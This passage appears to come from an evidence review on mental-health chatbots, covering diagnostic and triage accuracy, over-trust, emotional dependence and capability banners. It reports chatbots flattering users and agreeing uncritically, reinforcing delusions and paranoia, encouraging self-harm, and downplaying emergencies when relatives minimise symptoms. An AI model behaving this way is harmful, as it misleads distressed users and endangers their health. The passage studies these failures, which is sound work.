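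These results are compatible with the Oxford trial, because MAI-DxO chose its own questions and got the answers from a written case, while in the Oxford trial people with no medical training decided what to mention. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, made a related point about older multiple-choice tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO has not yet been tested with patients who forget things or are too embarrassed to answer. Microsoft plans to test it at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

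Ordinary chatbots may already have much of the ability that MAI-DxO uses. The Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes the improvement largely to the underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best. When Hua and colleagues typed the vomiting patient's first message into ChatGPT in July 2026, it was running a version of GPT-5.5. It replied with advice on fluids and bland food, and asked about major medical conditions only at the end.

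### Medication changes, suicide risk and psychosis

*Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a July 2026 review, describes a test in which an LLM with access to clinical guidelines chose next treatments for bipolar depression about as well as expert clinicians, and picked poor options less often than community clinicians did. But the review reports substantial gaps when models have to manage a patient over several exchanges. Stopping an antidepressant takes that kind of management, because the prescriber usually lowers the dose in steps and adjusts the plan after each one. A model that chose treatments well from a psychiatrist's notes could therefore still give the office worker bad advice about stopping.

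Chatbots also give dangerous advice too often for anyone to change a dose on their word alone. The opinion article *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites NOHARM, a test of 100 clinical cases that draws on the judgement of 29 physicians. The share of responses that could have caused severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. To choose between a chatbot and a doctor, one would also need the doctor's error rate on the same cases.

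Good average performance is not enough when responding to suicide risk, because one missed case can lead to a death. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) describes chatbots' ability to manage a crisis as limited and unpredictable, and warns that some have encouraged self-harm. It gives no error rate, and the models have changed since it was published.

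Tests with physical symptoms suggest when a chatbot might miss danger. When Hua and colleagues' patient wrote that his chest hurt, all three models opened with emergency warnings, but they mostly suggested home remedies for vaguer complaints. Hua and colleagues also describe a test by Ramaswamy and others of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, although the patient needed an emergency department. If family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests accounts for part of the failure.

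People with suicidal thoughts often play them down too. A chatbot may therefore respond well to a plain statement of intent but miss the risk when someone writes only that her family would manage fine without her. That is an inference from evidence on physical illness, and developers should test it directly. Such a test will be hard to score, because the psychiatrists who rated replies for Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly overall and disagreed most on subjects such as suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

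Psychosis and mania are even harder because the illness can distort the user's account. Someone who is becoming manic may write that she has never felt better and needs only three hours' sleep. A chatbot has only what she writes, while her sister may have noticed that she has given away her savings. Many chatbots also tend to agree with users, as the American Psychological Association points out, whereas clinicians learn when to challenge a patient.

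In an April 2026 survey of 1,242 American psychologists, 15% of those reporting on patients who used chatbots had seen distorted thinking or delusions in these patients, according to the medical reference service epocrates. We can't conclude from this that chatbots were the cause, since people with delusions use chatbots too. Also, only 6.3% of the psychologists invited to take the survey responded.

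### What a better model would not replace

Some reasons to involve a person concern accuracy, and better models may remove them. Developers can train a chatbot to ask about medication before it gives advice, or to disagree with a user more often. The American Psychological Association objects that most chatbots process mainly text or speech and so miss facial expressions and posture. A system with a camera might pick up some of those cues.

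A physical examination needs a person. An underactive thyroid can cause low mood and tiredness, and diagnosing it requires a blood test. MAI-DxO can order that test in a simulation, but in real life someone has to draw the blood.

Clinicians also have legal duties. The American Psychological Association notes that licensed providers in the United States must follow a code of ethics, report potential harm to the patient or others, and answer to a state board. A chatbot has no licence that a board could revoke, even if it is right more often than a psychologist. Lawmakers could impose similar duties on the company behind it, so this reason for needing a person could change without any improvement in the technology.

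A person is also needed when help requires the power to act. A psychiatrist can prescribe a drug, arrange a hospital bed or see a patient again tomorrow. Governments could allow AI systems to do some of this, and *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* reports that developers have already described "autonomous" systems for primary and emergency care. Until a user's own chatbot has such powers, it can only advise her to find someone who does.

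Knowledge of the person's life is the least clear-cut of these reasons. A chatbot that stores a year of nightly conversations may have more information about the office worker than a doctor who sees her twice a year. But it has only what she has told it, and a friend or a family doctor may know what she leaves out. The American Psychological Association lists an understanding of the user's history among the qualifications that chatbots lack, yet it also recommends limiting their memory so that users don't imagine a continuing relationship. Following that recommendation would leave a chatbot with even less of the user's history.

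### The APA's advice and people without a therapist

In a November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association recommends against relying on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment, but accepts that they may be a suitable supplement to an ongoing relationship with a therapist. Its main argument is that there is no scientific consensus that these products have the essential abilities of a trained professional, and that even the purpose-built ones lack large, high-quality trials.

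Someone without a therapist has no therapy for a chatbot to supplement. Kuta and colleagues, who were not replying to the association, argue that chatbots could help people who are waiting for care, who cannot afford therapy or whose problems are fairly mild. They cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in high-income countries. Only 23% of people with depression in those countries receive minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer ones. Waits for mental health services average more than three months.

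Their own trial partly supports that argument. It excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so it tested chatbots on people using them without a therapist's care, which the association advises against. Depression scores fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group without a chatbot. However, the trial lasted only three weeks and its participants were volunteers who were not seeking treatment, so it is weak evidence about how chatbots would affect someone with severe depression and no doctor.

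Psychologists' reports are mixed. In the April 2026 survey, 68% of those reporting on patients who used chatbots said the patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said the patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% reported that patients had become dependent. All of these patients already had a psychologist, so the survey can't show what happens to people without one.

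The American Psychological Association's advice has since become more specific. In its 2026 guide to appropriate and inappropriate uses, it suggests asking a chatbot for strategies that match research-backed therapies and prompting it to challenge one's thinking, according to the association's news release. It also tells users to verify any medical information with a health care practitioner, which again assumes they have one.

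Lack of access to care is a strong argument for using AI for listening and coping skills, where the trials show some benefit and a mistake usually does limited harm. It is a much weaker argument for using AI for medication and suicide risk, because a chatbot does not become more accurate when the user has no doctor. Telling that user to "see a professional" is not much help either, so a useful statement would name someone she can reach today, such as a pharmacist or a crisis line.

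### Wording that fits the evidence

The wording below applies to a general chatbot in late 2026. The lines on suicide and psychosis are based more on how much harm a mistake could do than on measured error rates.

| Task | What a truthful statement could tell the user |
|---|---|
| Listening and reflection | The AI can help you put your feelings into words. Feeling better afterwards does not mean that its advice was right. |
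| Explaining conditions | It is usually reliable on general facts. It may not know which of them apply to you. |
| Practising coping skills | A few weeks of practice may ease low mood. The evidence for anxiety is mixed. |
| Preparing for an appointment | Ask it for a short summary of your symptoms, medicines and questions. Check the summary before you use it. |
| Diagnosis | It can suggest possibilities to raise with a doctor. Do not use it to rule out a serious illness. |
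| Medication changes | It can explain what a drug does and why stopping suddenly may be risky. Ask a prescriber or pharmacist before you change a dose. |
| Suicide risk | It may miss how much danger you are in. Call a crisis line or emergency services, or tell someone who can be with you. |
| Psychosis and mania | If you are sleeping far less than usual without feeling tired, or people close to you are worried by a change in you, contact a clinician, even if you feel well. |
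| Long-term therapy | Most trials have followed people for eight weeks or less. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can replace a therapist over months or years. |

Developers would need to recheck the performance claims whenever they change the model or its instructions. A short instruction from Hua and colleagues changed how the same three models opened a conversation, so a claim tested on last month's version may already be wrong.

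## How over-trust develops and what harm it does

A capability statement that describes each task separately helps only if users keep the tasks separate, but tasks blend together in conversation. Suppose the office worker asks a chatbot to soften an angry email to her manager and mentions that she has hardly slept. The chatbot rewrites the email and adds that her week sounds exhausting. She replies, telling it more than she meant to. A few nights later, awake at 2 a.m., she opens the chatbot just to talk.

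Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people commonly come to AI emotional support without looking for it. They say routine use gradually becomes personal, and the AI's warm reply exceeds the user's expectations. The user then thinks more highly of what AI can offer and is more likely to choose it over a person next time. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. Their paper is a review and an argument, so the support for each step depends on the studies behind it.

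### From tasks to confidences

Interviews support the idea that people gradually slide into using chatbots for emotional support. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues) cites a study in which none of the participants had first used a chatbot for mental health, and several had started with programming. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 Americans who used general chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. Most had started using them for work, school or looking things up, and many had not noticed their use changing. One noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

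Both studies recruited people who had ended up using chatbots for support, so they can't show how many users never do. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. A fifth of the participants had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

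A chatbot's record of good work may not be enough to make someone confide in it. The best evidence comes from a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to daily conversations with ChatGPT on personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports whether the same people said, before and after the month, that they would talk about personal issues with AI, a person, both or neither.

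| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of impersonal conversation changed almost nothing, so the effect seems to have come from the personal conversations. However, the impersonal prompts were discussion topics, such as how historical events shaped technology. They gave people no chance to see the chatbot fix a formula, and a year of reliable office help might have a different effect.

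The answers are also stated preferences, which may not match what people do when they need support. The analysis covers only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who kept up with the daily conversations and surveys. Even in the personal group, far more people said at the end of the study that they would choose a person than an AI.

Two shorter experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* looked at the effect of a single conversation. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then texted for five minutes with one or the other, assigned without regard to their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

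Most of that gap came from a change among the people who had talked to a stranger, rather than from a strong pull towards AI. In the AI group, about 68% had already preferred AI before the conversation, and the overall share barely moved. In the stranger group, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to under 46%. These people had found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. Someone who always takes her troubles to a chatbot can't find out that a person would have been kinder than she feared.

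Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day, and blocked more than thirty such products. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more in-person contact. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the ban ended, the groups still differed in loneliness. Mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

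In 7.7% of the written comments from the two-week group, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI. Most of these users used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so AI may replace some human contact even when people don't use it for company. The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations could explain part of such a small effect.

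None of this shows that a higher opinion of AI support is a mistake. People who had wanted to talk to a human but got an AI raised their rating of its emotional support after five minutes, to the level that people who chose the AI had expected from the start. Since chatbots do write warm replies, that may be a fair correction. But the office worker would be wrong to treat a warm reply about her bad week as evidence that the AI is reliable about her antidepressant. These experiments didn't test whether people make that inference. *Tailored to you* cites work by Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes, though that alone doesn't show over-reliance.

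### Why people check less

People's tone gives some indication of how sure they are. A pharmacist who is unsure usually sounds unsure, so her customer relies on the answer less. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that chatbots often write with the same fluency and confidence whether or not the content is accurate. A user therefore can't reliably judge a chatbot's accuracy by its tone, the way she would judge a pharmacist's.

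Warmth and agreement make the problem worse because they give the user less reason to object. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, which can reward agreement over accuracy, and Dohnány and colleagues note that users typically underestimate how much a chatbot flatters them. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them substantially more likely to agree uncritically, especially when the user had disclosed something vulnerable, so the chatbot may be least likely to challenge the office worker on the night she most needs it.

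In the four-week trial, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end. With each standard deviation increase in validation, the odds of choosing AI roughly doubled (odds ratio 1.98). This is a correlation, and people who already liked confiding in AI may have given it more feelings to validate.

A chatbot's constant availability removes the delay in which a user might get a second opinion. Someone who is frightened at two in the morning would otherwise have to wait for a friend to wake up, and by eight the worry may have passed or the friend may have talked her out of acting on it. A chatbot answers at once, which is a real benefit to her but also lets her act before anyone else has heard her plan.

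Distress itself weakens judgement. Pendse and colleagues bring together clinical research on how it changes the way people take in information:

- They see more threats around them and read neutral information as negative or as being about themselves.
- They find it harder to process and reflect on anything new.
- They jump to conclusions from limited information and fall back on habit.
- In acute distress, they more readily accept new information as fact and act on it as an instruction, particularly if it seems to come from an authority.

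A chatbot can easily seem like an authority. In one of the interview studies that Pendse and colleagues cite, a user called ChatGPT's output "pure science" and said that "ChatGPT is telling me what is correct to do". A therapist's first session normally includes role induction, an explanation of what the therapist can and can't offer, but a chatbot that someone opened for help with a spreadsheet gives no such explanation.

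The clinical findings concern distress in general, so applying them to chatbots is an inference, though a reasonable one. Not all of them suggest that distress leads to too much trust. Someone who reads neutral words as hostile may take a sensible suggestion to see a doctor as a rejection and ignore it. Distress probably makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than making them believe everything.

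People do keep some of their critical sense. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment by Landes and others that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. That should protect users against plainly weak arguments, but it does little against a well-written answer that lacks a fact about the user's medical history.

### The reinforcing loop

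Dohnány and colleagues describe how chatbots and users influence each other. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so the beliefs a user expresses help shape its next answer. The researchers call the result bidirectional belief amplification and compare it to *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share and strengthen the same delusion.

In their example, a person whose colleagues did not invite them to lunch asks a chatbot whether the team is trying to exclude them. A chatbot that tends to agree treats the suspicion as reasonable, and the person becomes more certain because they give more weight to information that fits what they already think. They then describe other incidents with that suspicion in mind, which leads the chatbot to give a more suspicious reply. The person feels that a knowledgeable outsider has confirmed the idea, although the chatbot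 has done little more than confidently restate what they told it.

The researchers tested this with 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing the worried employee and the other the chatbot. A third copy scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from the simulated user predicted a more paranoid reply from the chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45), which in turn predicted a more paranoid message from the user (0.37).

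If we read those coefficients as points on the ten-point scale, an extra point of paranoia in the user's message leads to an extra 0.45 points in the reply, which leads to about 0.17 (0.45 × 0.37) in the user's next message. After one more round, about 0.03 remains. The effect of user and chatbot responding to each other therefore fades on its own. For suspicion to keep growing, something else has to sustain it, such as the user's own tendency to stay suspicious from one message to the next or a chatbot that encourages the idea.

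Some of the simulated chatbots reinforced the simulated user's paranoia because the researchers had instructed them to play characters ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. These characters were meant to represent habits that a chatbot might acquire over a long relationship with one user. The simulation shows that a language model adapts to paranoid messages in ways that could be unhelpful, but it can't show that a person would respond as the simulated user did.

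For real people, the evidence covers separate parts of the loop. Pendse and colleagues cite adversarial tests in which models increasingly went along with delusions and offered a safety intervention in only a third of cases. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced people's mood. Neither paper reports a study that followed real users closely enough to show a chatbot strengthening a belief turn by turn. Dohnány and colleagues also call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

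They expect the risk to be greatest for people whose illness affects how they form beliefs. People with psychosis tend to become overconfident on little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a listener who can't reject them, and so have fewer friends to question a strange idea. The clinicians among the authors report seeing similar dynamics in British patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

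### What experiments show about harm

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; later published in *NEJM AI*) is the most direct test of whether people can tell good medical advice from bad. The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 real questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, about 100 members of the public rated doctors' and AI answers without knowing which was which.

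| | Accurate AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |

People trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow them. In a separate experiment, they could not identify the source, guessing correctly about half the time. The study therefore shows that readers miss errors in fluent medical text, not that they trust machines more. In a third experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers more when the label said a doctor had written them.

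These figures may not apply directly to a chatbot in 2026. GPT-3 is several generations old and newer models make fewer errors, although readers who can't spot an error in GPT-3's prose are unlikely to find it easier in better prose. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians answered "maybe", even if none rejected it, so some of those answers may have been incomplete rather than dangerous. The participants were also imagining someone else's illness and could not ask follow-up questions.

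The MIT and OpenAI trial measured emotional dependence, which includes feeling distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people, even after accounting for their starting levels on each measure. People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it.

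The trial did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot or how much they trusted it, so these findings are correlations. A bad month could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so it is unclear whether trust led to dependence or dependence led to trust. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group that did not use AI, so the change of season could be responsible.

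The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics, and the results don't fit well with the usual account of emotional use. At average levels of use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, those assigned non-personal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own, so a rule that flagged only emotional conversations would miss them.

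*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports another month-long trial, which compared AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that did not. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on users' emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional issues ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, a difference too small for most of them to notice.

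A month of moderate use seems to do little harm to the average volunteer. But a few people could be seriously harmed without changing the average much, and participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent only about five minutes a day with the chatbot. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial did not cover people who talk to a companion app for hours.

### Over-reliance in real conversations

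Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were only role-play. They defined over-reliance as emotional reliance that became increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's ability to decide for themselves. They did not count affection or frequent use as a problem.

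At least one behaviour linked to over-reliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, and the behaviours did not necessarily lead to it. Treating every such behaviour as a danger sign would therefore raise many false alarms. The researchers suggest looking instead for behaviours that recur and combine.

Neither percentage is an estimate for all users, because people who donate their chats may differ from those who keep them private. Transcripts also include only the harm that users write about. A user who has stopped seeing her friends may never mention it to the chatbot. Another may write about a terrible week that had nothing to do with the app.

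Reddit posts give more detail about what dependence is like but even less about how common it is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. The writers described comfort and a safe place to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. The researchers had searched for words related to attachment and distress, so troubled users were bound to be prominent.

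### What individual cases can establish

The most serious reports describe harm to individual users. Pendse and colleagues recount press stories of users who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient and that they had made revolutionary scientific discoveries. The chatbot's replies reinforced these beliefs. They also cite a collection of psychosis cases with a common pattern, in which the person began by using the chatbot for everyday tasks, came to regard it as an authority, and then asked it personal questions. Shi and colleagues describe the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family said ChatGPT had presented itself as his truest confidant.

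The Florida pastor alleges delayed medical care in his lawsuit over his pulmonary embolism. A case like his is in some ways easier to assess than one about a delusion, because a doctor can say what earlier treatment would probably have achieved. His case still depends on what he told the chatbot, what it replied and whether he would otherwise have gone to hospital sooner.

A well-documented case shows that a kind of harm can happen, and developers shouldn't wait to learn how common it is before fixing its cause. But cases can't show how often the harm happens. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week. If one user in a million came to serious harm, that would be 700 people, enough for years of news coverage. The true rate could also be far higher, because someone who quietly stops a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice, and relapses months later, may never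 connect the two.

Cases are also weak evidence about cause, because heavy use could be an early symptom of an illness such as mania, a cause of further decline, or both.

### People who use AI with their eyes open

Many users do not slip into trusting an AI without noticing. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, asked 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly to keep diaries for two weeks, then interviewed them and read 75 of their chats. All 24 valued the convenience. Their trust came partly from familiarity, as the AI adapted to them, but also from a fairly nuanced understanding of what it was and from knowing that they controlled the conversation.

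In the chats, however, Volpato and colleagues found that the AI's language was uniformly personal, positive and persuasive, and that it seemed to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. A user who describes AI sensibly in an interview can still forget what it is during a conversation. Namvarpour and colleagues saw something similar in the Reddit posts, where people who knew that their companion was artificial still felt guilt and grief over it.

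The diary study was small, and its participants were mostly young city-dwellers in Britain who were not taking mental health medication. Their good sense may not be typical of people who are more seriously ill.

Some people who have little faith in AI rely on it anyway because they have no better option. Vecchione and colleagues' participants kept using chatbots despite worrying about dependence, one-sided validation and privacy. One had given up therapy because of the cost. Another could not afford $200 or even a discounted online service. A participant who wished for a person to talk to said they had no one. Most, though, used the chatbot to supplement other support, such as when a therapist was unavailable, and not to replace it.

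A message meant to correct trust by stating the limits of AI would tell these users little that they don't know. Lower trust might not change their behaviour either, because they lack an alternative. An outsider looking at their hours of use could easily conclude that they misjudge chatbots, when the cause is a shortage of therapists.

Reliance can also fall without a warning. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who used AI to manage their relationships. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, because they had learned from it how to communicate on their own. About half the participants saw little or no effect on their relationships, but most of them still wanted to keep using it.

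### The harm of refusing useful help

People can under-trust an answer because they know it came from an AI. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to rate doctors' and AI answers to the same patients' questions. Physicians who did not know the source rated the two about equally, while those who did know rated the AI answers as less accurate, weaker and less complete. The two panels were small and had mostly different members, but the result suggests that some experts reject sound advice because of its source. A patient who shows her doctor a correct answer from a chatbot could lose the benefit of it if the doctor dismisses it.

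Lay people can make the same mistake before they have tried the product. In the five-minute experiments, participants who wanted a human listener expected much less emotional support from an AI than it gave them. If they had been free to avoid the AI, they would have kept that low expectation. This does little harm if a friend is available, but more if the alternative to a chatbot is a night alone.

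Such a person usually gives up only a modest benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports that in the Flourish trial, the app helped students feel calmer and kept some other positive moods from declining, and that it mainly improved positive feelings rather than reducing depression or anxiety. For medical questions, the loss could be larger. If the office worker dismisses a correct warning that stopping her tablets suddenly may cause withdrawal symptoms, because it came from a chatbot, she is no safer than if she had believed a wrong answer.

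## Capability statements shown before use

A capability statement can tell users what a chatbot can and can't help with, as a therapist might in a first session. Developers can display it on an opening screen or as a banner that stays above the chat. If a user knew in advance that the chatbot explains antidepressants well but can't judge whether she should stop taking one, she might trust each kind of answer about as much as it deserves.

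### What a banner can contain

*A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) advises developers to make clear which situations a chatbot can handle and to direct users to professionals when necessary. It cites evidence that users were unsure how much to trust a chatbot's information and did not know its limitations.

A full statement would cover what the chatbot does well, what it does badly, how often it is wrong, when to turn to a person and what happens to the user's data. The table compares a vague banner with a specific one for the same imaginary support chatbot. The error rate and the data terms are invented.

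| | Vague banner | Specific banner |
|---|---|---|
| Does well | Here to support you, day or night. | It can help you put a bad day into words, explain what a panic attack is and guide you through a breathing exercise. |
| Does badly | It can make mistakes. | It often lacks the facts to judge whether you should change a medicine. It may miss how much danger you are in. |
| How often it is wrong | (nothing) | In our tests, 1 in 12 people who asked about stopping a medicine got unsafe advice. |
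| When to turn to a person | It is not a substitute for professional care. | Ask a pharmacist or prescriber before you change a dose. If you are thinking of ending your life, call a crisis line or emergency services. |
| Data | We take your privacy seriously. | We keep conversations for 30 days, and our staff may read them. You can delete them in Settings. |

The vague banner may be true, but it is of little use to the office worker. "It can make mistakes" applies as much to a breathing exercise as to a question about her antidepressant, so if she took it seriously, she would trust both less. She also doesn't learn from it whether tonight's question needs professional care. The specific banner names her question and someone who can answer it.

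The specific banner has drawbacks too. It is about four times as long, and someone who opened the chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has little reason to read about medicines. Its list is also bound to be incomplete, while a vague warning covers everything. A user with an eating disorder who finds no mention of eating disorders in the list may conclude that the chatbot is safe for her.

The error rate is the hardest line to fill in. It has to be measured with people using the chatbot, because a model tested alone can score far higher than its users do, as the Oxford-led trial showed. No such figure exists for much of emotional support, partly because clinicians disagree about which replies are bad. A developer without a figure could write "Nobody has measured how often this advice is wrong", which is more informative than leaving the line out.

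The line about data matters because some users think chatbots are more private than they are. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop with 13 people aged 18 to 24 in the United States. One participant preferred chatbots to friends, who might gossip, because "a chatbot is private and it just stays there". Zhang and colleagues recommend telling users what the developer collects, who can read it, how long the developer keeps it and how to delete it, all before the chatbot invites them to talk about their mental health.

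*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) recommends rules that require general-purpose chatbots to collect less data and disclose how they share it, without making users responsible for protecting themselves. Collecting less data protects users even if they never read a banner.

### How an expectation affects later trust

A banner is meant to set an expectation that the user applies to the chatbot's replies. A user who expects weak advice on medication may notice that the chatbot never asked about her dose, while one who expects expert advice may read the same reply and notice only that it sounds sensible.

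In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University tested whether describing a chatbot differently beforehand changes how people rate it. They gave 160 people the same GPT-3 mental health chatbot but introduced it in three ways. According to Scientific American, they told one group that it was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives and another that its training had given it empathy. They warned the third group that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service. People then talked to it for 10 to 30 minutes and rated it from 1 to 7.

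| Introduction | The chatbot is trustworthy | It gives effective mental health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 4.52 |
| No motive | 4.59 | 3.65 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 |

People told that the chatbot was caring rated its advice almost a point higher than people told that it had no motives. The warning about manipulation reduced trust but hardly affected ratings of the advice.

People also accepted the favourable description more readily. Most of those told that the chatbot was caring believed it, according to MIT News, while Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that only 24% of those warned about its motives saw it as malicious. If capability statements work the same way, users may believe a chatbot's stated strengths and discount its stated weaknesses. But this comparison may be too pessimistic, because an accusation of bad motives is harder to accept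 than a plain admission that a chatbot is poor at medication questions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 150 people and ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot that follows fixed rules. Average trust stayed close to 2 out of 7 whatever people had heard beforehand. ELIZA's replies often made no sense, however it was introduced. An introduction probably matters most when the replies are good enough to interpret in more than one way, as current chatbots' replies usually are.

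An introduction may also affect what the chatbot writes. The messages of people who decided that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative became more negative as the conversation went on, and so did its replies. The MIT Media Lab describes this as a feedback loop in which the user and the AI reinforce the user's beliefs about the AI. But the cause is uncertain, because a negative conversation could also have led people to suspect the chatbot.

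These were single sessions, and an expectation can fade as people gain experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives sound medication advice in 7 out of 10 conversations. Without a banner, a user expects sound advice in 9 out of 10, and an accurate banner lowers this to 7. She gives her starting expectation as much weight as ten conversations. She then has 20 real conversations. The advice is sound in 14 of them, but she counts 19 as sound because wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones.

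After 20 conversations, she expects sound advice (7 + 19) / 30 = 87% of the time with the banner, compared with (9 + 19) / 30 = 93% without it. The banner initially removed an error of 20 percentage points, but she is now overconfident again by 17 points, only about 7 fewer than without it.

If she had recognised all six bad answers, her expectation would have stayed at 70%. A banner's effect may therefore last longer if the banner also teaches her to spot bad answers, for instance by telling her not to rely on medication advice from a chatbot that hasn't asked about her dose and history.

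### Two messages about an imagined chatbot

Zhang and colleagues tested a warning about professional limits and a promise about privacy, two messages that a developer could put in a banner. They used a vignette experiment, in which people read a scenario and say what they would think or do. The 768 college students imagined that their university had introduced a chatbot for general questions about stress, sleep, study pressure and where to find help.

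The researchers randomly assigned 192 students to each of four versions of the description, which included the warning, the promise, both or neither. The warning said that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, psychotherapy, crisis intervention or medical treatment, and that users should contact professionals or emergency services if their distress was severe or urgent. The promise was that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect mental health data, avoid using identifiable information for unrelated purposes and explain how it handled users' information.

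The students then answered questions on five-point scales. The table gives the average for each group.

| | Neither message | Promise only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the chatbot's limits | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Risk of over-reliance | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot as limited support | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |

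Overall, the warning raised awareness of limits by 0.96 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect. By itself, it also reduced the risk of over-reliance and increased the intention to seek help, each by about 0.6 standard deviations. Both results improved further when students also read the privacy promise.

Students who read an honest warning about the chatbot's limits were slightly more willing to use it, although developers might fear that such a warning would drive users away. The students were asked about using the chatbot as a supplement in appropriate situations, which a person can be happy to do while understanding its limits.

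The privacy promise alone increased willingness to use the chatbot more than the warning did, but it barely changed the risk of over-reliance. A company that showed only the promise could gain users without making them much more careful.

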